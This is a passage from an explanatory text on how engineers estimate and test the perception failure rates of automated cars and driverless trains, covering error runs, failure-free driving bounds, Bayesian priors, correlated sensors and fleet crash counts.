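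Oboril and colleagues calculated in the other direction using the academic detector whose three severe misses lasted 17 frames in total. The 25,200 frames came from 1.4 hours of recordings by the ride-hailing company Lyft, so the rate was 12.1 missed frames per hour. The published rate is "12.1 errors/second", which cannot be right because the recordings contain only five frames per second. Multiplying 12.1 by 0.199 gives 2.4 collisions per hour, or one every 1,490 seconds. The published figure is 1,523 seconds, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

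The paper acknowledges that this calculation treats every frame as a new situation. Counting the three misses as three events lowers the error rate to 2.1 per hour and raises the mean time between collisions from about 0.4 hours to about 2.3 hours.

Even 2.3 hours is a very rough estimate. It is based on only three events, so statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 0.8 to 11 hours. The Lyft recordings are not from motorways, because no public motorway dataset was large enough. The model also counts every severe miss in a dangerous situation as a collision, although these misses lasted only 1.1 seconds on average. In the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 54 km/h, an interruption had to last at least 1.97 seconds to be dangerous. Oboril and colleagues chose the detector only to illustrate the method, and expect a real car with several kinds of sensors to do much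 better.

### Counting runs of errors

Berk and colleagues had already proposed a better unit than the single frame. They define λ₁ as the rate at which runs of at least one error occur, λ₂ as the rate of runs of at least two, and so on. Each rate follows from the one before:

λⱼ = λⱼ₋₁ × (probability of another error after j − 1 in a row)

Suppose a sensor takes 20 measurements a second and produces four runs of errors per hour. Half the time, the first error in a run is followed by a second. Each later error is followed by another 80% of the time. Runs of at least ten errors, which last at least half a second, then occur 4 × 0.5 × 0.8⁸ = 0.34 times per hour, or about once every three hours.

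The probabilities of continuing describe how successive errors depend on each other, so the method does not assume that the errors are independent. The rate of runs long enough to be dangerous for a particular car could replace λₚ in the collision model, which would remove the need to choose between 17 errors and three.

Weather changes the error rate over hours instead of seconds, so Berk and colleagues handle it separately, with a weighted average like the one for low sun. In their example, the weather is 65% sun, 15% rain, 15% cloud and 5% snow, and the test drives need the same mix.

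### Whether errors occur in dangerous situations

The collision model assumes that errors are as likely in dangerous situations as in others. Suppose instead that they are r times as frequent there. The share of errors that occur in dangerous situations is then

rp / (rp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.199 and three misses in 1.4 hours, the results are:

| Error rate in dangerous situations, compared with others | Share of errors in dangerous situations | Mean time between collisions |
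|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 4.7% | 9.9 hours |
| Equal | 19.9% | 2.3 hours |
| Five times | 55% | 0.8 hours |
| Errors occur only there | 100% | 0.5 hours |

Under this assumption, the true collision rate here could be at most five times the calculated one, because a fifth of all driving time counts as dangerous in the model. The possible error is much larger for rare dangers. If a car has a pedestrian in its path for one second in every ten hours, p is 1 in 36,000, and the true collision rate could be up to 36,000 times the calculated one.

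Misperceptions may be either less or more likely in dangerous situations. A vehicle close ahead fills more of the sensor's view, so it should be easier to detect. But fog makes vehicles harder to detect and avoid, as does an accident that leaves a lorry lying across the road. An error can also create the danger, since a car that stops detecting the vehicle ahead may speed up towards it.

The calculation involves some dependence because a car can fail to detect a vehicle ahead only if there is one, but 0.199 is a share of all driving time, including time on an empty road. If a vehicle were close ahead only half the time, and all the dangerous situations fell in that half, the correct factor would be about 0.4 and the mean time between collisions would drop from 2.3 hours to 1.2.

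The two datasets cannot settle the question. HighD was filmed from above, so it has no car sensor data, and the Lyft data lacked detailed speeds for other vehicles. HighD also shows human drivers, and Oboril and colleagues note that automated cars may get into dangerous situations more or less often than they do. Developers who record sensor data and traffic together can avoid the assumption by directly measuring the error rate in dangerous situations.

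### Mobileye's use of the figure

Mobileye uses mean time between failures mainly to compare a whole driving system with human drivers. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) call it "one key benchmark so far" and describe it as a test of whether the system has accidents or causes harm less often than an average human. In an interview about Mobileye published by Carrier Management (2024), the interviewee said that a driver who is allowed to use a phone cannot be blamed for a crash, so the mean time between failures should be "much higher than human statistics".

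According to AEEmobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, a summary of a Mobileye paper, a self-driving system must have a mean time between failures at least as long as human drivers' and take no unreasonable risks, with a public boundary between reasonable and unreasonable risks. The second condition is needed because a car could beat the human average while consistently failing to see people in wheelchairs.

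On an undated methodology page, Mobileye says that fewer perception mistakes always make a car both safer and better, whereas more cautious driving can make it safer but less useful. This is true if the mistakes are of the same kind, but a detector that makes fewer mistakes could be more dangerous than one that makes many brief ones if its mistakes come one after another in longer runs.

### Bounds from failure-free driving

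A manufacturer can also estimate a failure rate by driving and counting failures, without modelling their causes. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate A, the probability of driving a distance d without one is exp(−Ad). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than A, the car must drive far enough for this probability to fall to 5%:

d = −ln(0.05)/A ≈ 3/A

The car therefore has to drive, without a failure, three times the average distance between failures it is supposed to achieve. A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to road deaths. The US had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so an automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without one to show that it was as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars travelling at 25 miles per hour day and night would need about twelve and a half years.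 The calculation assumes that the car and its conditions do not change in that time.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) traces the same formula to an example in ISO 21448, where an emergency-braking system must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If the system brakes without reason even once during the test, it fails. The testers cannot keep driving until the average looks good enough, because this would let more unsafe systems pass.

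The result for a single sensor is similar. Berk and colleagues calculated that a sensor must run for 19.2 million hours without a safety-relevant error, including 960,000 hours in snow, to show with 95% probability that it makes fewer than one such error per 10 million hours. A hundred cars driving day and night would take 22 years, and a single error would roughly double the time required. The formula above gives 30 million hours for the error-free test. The lower figure comes from Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior distribution describing what the engineer believes before the test. Berk and colleagues chose a standard prior meant to express ignorance, but different ways of expressing ignorance can change the required time by millions of hours.

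They prefer the Bayesian method partly because engineers misread the classical one. Suppose that 20 of 100 sensor designs meet the target, half of those pass the test, and 5% of the other 80 pass by luck. Ten good designs and four bad ones then reach the market, so 29% of the released designs miss the target even though each passed a test at 95% confidence.

### Splitting the rate

Engineers can test over a much shorter distance if they count an event that happens more often than harm. In one method that Betschinske and colleagues review, engineers calculate how many unwanted brakings cause one injury. Suppose a vehicle is following closely in a tenth of these brakings, its driver cannot avoid a collision in a fifth of those cases, and half of the collisions cause an injury. Then one unwanted braking in 100 causes an injury. If one injury per 10 million kilometres is acceptable, so is one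 unwanted braking per 100,000 kilometres, and the required test distance falls from 30 million kilometres to 300,000.

Another method estimates separately how often a triggering event occurs and how often the system fails when it does. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car at most once per 10,000 kilometres, and the manufacturer wants fewer than one collision from a missed pedestrian per 10 million kilometres. The detector may then miss at most one such pedestrian in 1,000. If the encounter rate and the miss probability are each estimated with 97.5% confidence, the combined collision rate has at least 95% confidence, and testing the detector requires about 3,700 encounters without a miss. Collecting that many on public roads would take about 37 million kilometres of driving, but testers can stage them on a track or find them in existing recordings.

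The best reason for estimating misperceptions and exposure separately is that each can be measured without the other. A city can count pedestrians without an automated car, and developers don't have to wait for pedestrians to appear before testing a detector. The key assumption is that the tested encounters are as difficult as real ones, or that the results are reweighted as in scenario testing.

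Betschinske and colleagues warn that overlooking dependence between the factors can invalidate the result. They also warn that some factors may depend on the system itself, so data from an older model may not apply. They assessed ten approaches to reducing test drives and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### What engineers believed before the test

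A company may have good reasons to trust a car before driving any test miles, such as a simple, thoroughly verified emergency-stop system. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how to use such reasons without overstating what is known. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only two prior beliefs, which are the probability θ that the car meets an ambitious goal g and the lowest failure rate that is physically possible. Many prior distributions fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

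Suppose the company wants confidence c that the fatality rate is below a bound b. If there are no fatalities, the least favourable distribution puts all of the probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above b, where fatality-free miles do least to rule it out. Bayes' theorem then gives the number of miles required:

n = ln[ (c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) / θ) ] / (b − g)

Zhao and colleagues take the 2013 human fatality rate as b and a rate 100 times lower as g. For 95% confidence, the results differ greatly with the prior belief:

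| Method | Fatality-free miles |
|---|---|
| RAND's calculation | 275 million |
| 90% prior belief that the car meets the goal | 69 million |
| 10% prior belief that the car meets the goal | 476 million |

A company that started with a 95% belief would need no test miles, so the method depends on whether the prior belief is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation, verification and the record of similar systems. A learned detector has few predecessors with long records. A 90% belief in an emergency-stop system is justified only if the system can recognize danger without relying on the same detector.

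The strong prior also stops helping if the car has accidents. After 43 fatalities, showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles under the classical calculation and about 79 billion under conservative Bayesian inference, even with the 90% belief. Conservative Bayesian inference is still practical for less demanding targets. With a goal of one failure per 10,000 miles and the same 90% belief that the vehicle meets it, under 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to show a rate below one per 1,000.

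Zhao and colleagues extend the method to updates, which matter for regularly retrained detectors. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million fatality-free miles. If engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because they have no direct 90% belief about the new version, only a weaker belief that it is at least as good as the old one. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to another city.

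### Sensors that fail together

Redundant sensors can also reduce testing. Berk and colleagues consider a system that takes the majority vote of three identical sensors, so it errs only if at least two sensors err in the same twentieth of a second. If each sensor errs independently once per 10 million hours, the system errs about once per 2 × 10¹⁸ hours.

The analysis then adds a correlation between the sensors, which for rare errors is nearly the same as the probability that a second sensor fails when the first one does. A correlation of only 1 in 100,000 makes the system's error rate about seven million times higher than it would be if the sensors were independent. Redundancy is still valuable, because the system's error rate remains more than 30,000 times lower than a single sensor's.

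Correlation also determines how much testing each sensor needs if the system as a whole may make only one error per 10 million hours. The row for 0.01 is a further calculation with the same formulas:

| Correlation | Permitted errors per sensor | Error-free test hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 per 20 hours | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 1 per 3,000 hours | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | 1 per 300,000 hours | 570,000 |
| 1 | 1 per 10 million hours | 19.2 million |

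The figure of 40 hours depends on showing that the correlation is low. Berk and colleagues expect this to require more testing but do not say how much. A rough calculation suggests that doing it by counting simultaneous errors on the road would remove the entire saving in test hours. To show that the correlation is below 0.0001, testers would need to see about 30,000 errors without two sensors failing together. At the permitted rate, three sensors produce one error per 1,000 hours between them, so this would take 30 million hours.

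Engineers therefore need other evidence that sensors fail for different reasons, such as the fact that darkness affects a camera but not a radar. Engineers can also test the sensors together in the conditions most likely to make both fail, such as heavy rain. It is much harder to argue that two cameras with differently trained networks fail independently, because both get a poor image of the same person in a dark coat.

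### Testing the neighbourhood of an image

Another approach is meant to get more information from each test image. Engineers divide the possible images into small regions, each around an image whose correct label they know. For each region, they estimate how often the car will encounter an image from it and what share of slightly altered versions of the labelled image the network gets wrong, which is a measure of the network's local robustness. Multiplying the two estimates for each region and adding up the products gives the probability of failure per image.

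Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely regions. In 9,990 of them the network errs on one altered image in 100,000, and in the other ten it errs on 2% of altered images. The overall error rate is about 0.00001 + 0.00002 = 0.00003, and two thirds of it comes from the ten regions, which would probably pass a test that used one image from each region.

The calculation assumes that the regions cover what the car will see, that every image in a region has the same correct label, and that engineers can estimate how often images from each region will occur. All three assumptions are plausible for small images of digits but doubtful for a road camera, partly because slightly altering the pixels in an image of a pedestrian will never produce a pedestrian under an umbrella. The method could be useful for comparing two versions of a detector, but the failure rate it gives for a car is not yet credible.

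### Obstacle detection on railways

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses a similar division into regions to make a complete estimate for driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h on open tracks. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is on it. The paper allows this at most once per 10 million hours, the limit for the second-highest of four safety levels.

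Their design has three modules, each with one channel that uses a neural network and another that uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report that the track is clear. An obstacle therefore goes undetected only if all six channels miss it.

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Published results suggested that current channels would miss at least 2%.
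2. If the two channels in a module are independent, the module misses 0.04² = 0.0016 of obstacles.
3. If the modules are also independent, all three miss the same obstacle with probability 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion.
4. The train encounters an obstacle or degraded images twice a day, so the hazard occurs 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, about 300 times less often than the limit allows.

(The paper gives the rate for one module as 0.00006 per hour, but its own inputs give 0.00013. The final result is unaffected.)

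The estimate depends on whether the channels miss obstacles independently. At two obstacles a day, the system meets its limit only if it misses fewer than about one obstacle in 800,000. Suppose that one obstacle in 1,000 is a kind that no channel recognizes, such as a grey concrete block on grey ballast at dusk. The hazard rate is then about 0.00008 per hour, 800 times the limit, even if the channels detect every other obstacle.

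Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of independence between channels, which checks whether the pixels that led one channel to its answer are related to those that led the other to its own. This can reveal channels that work in the same way, but channels that rely on different pixels can still both fail in poor light. Comparing their misses directly would be more convincing. Among 10,000 obstacles, two independent channels should both miss about 16, so 100 joint misses would disprove independence. Six independent channels should all miss the same obstacle only 4 times in a billion, which no test set is large enough to check.

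They also propose a test for kinds of obstacles that the network overlooks. Testers group the images that the network recognizes as obstacles into classes, then draw random images of obstacles until every class has appeared. They then calculate how many more images they would need to find a hypothetical overlooked class. If they find none in those images, they conclude with a stated confidence that no such class exists.

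The classes help show that the test has exercised the whole network, but they do not make rare obstacles easier to find. If one obstacle in 10,000 is of a particular kind, testers need about 30,000 random obstacle images to have a 95% chance of seeing an example, by the same calculation as for any failure-free test. The images also have to represent what ends up on railway tracks.

In a later report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) develop the test to give an upper confidence limit for the network's remaining error probability. They argue that such trains can be certified today if assessors use ISO 21448 and UL 4600 alongside the older railway standards. As the earlier paper explains, the railway standards alone are not enough because they accept redundancy as protection against random hardware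 faults but not against the errors of a trained network.

Comparing the system with a human driver may set a more attainable target. According to *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025), railway standards already use human error probability, the rate at which people make errors in a task. Other possible measures are the driver's reaction time and the distance at which the driver notices an obstacle. Human drivers probably miss more than one obstacle in 800,000, so a system could miss obstacles well above that rate and still improve on them.

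### Crash rates of whole fleets

Once automated cars are in service, their operators can count crashes directly. This avoids most of the assumptions above, because the count reflects every dependence between errors and dangerous situations.

Deaths are too rare to be informative early on. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2020 that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. At the 2013 human rate, the expected number of fatal events over that distance is 0.2, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have an 80% chance of having none. Less severe crashes provide evidence sooner. On German motorways, an accident with severe or fatal injuries occurs every 12.7 million kilometres, so 38 million kilometres without one would show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse.

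The crash rate also puts an upper bound on the harm caused by perception errors, and calculating it requires no access to the software. If a fleet has 40 serious crashes in 200 million miles, perception errors caused at most one serious crash per 5 million miles under the conditions in which the fleet drove.

But a crash rate does not show how often perception fails. These two hypothetical fleets have the same number of crashes caused by perception:

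| Fleet | Safety-relevant perception errors | Share that lead to a crash | Crashes caused by perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per million miles |
| B | 1 per 100,000 miles | 1 in 10 | 1 per million miles |

Fleet A has the worse detector but usually has time to recover from errors, perhaps because it drives slowly on dry streets. If both fleets moved to faster roads and made errors as often as before, B's crash rate could rise at most tenfold, while A's could in principle rise a thousandfold. A regulator who knew only the crash rates would have no reason to treat the two requests differently.

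Official crash causes do not identify perception failures, and the official cause of the Tempe crash left out perception. When a car brakes for an object that does not exist and is hit from behind, the police may well blame the driver behind. An operator can get a better count of perception failures by replaying the sensor recordings from every crash and comparing the software's output with what was there. It should do the same for a random sample of uneventful trips, because an error that something else corrects in time does not cause a crash.
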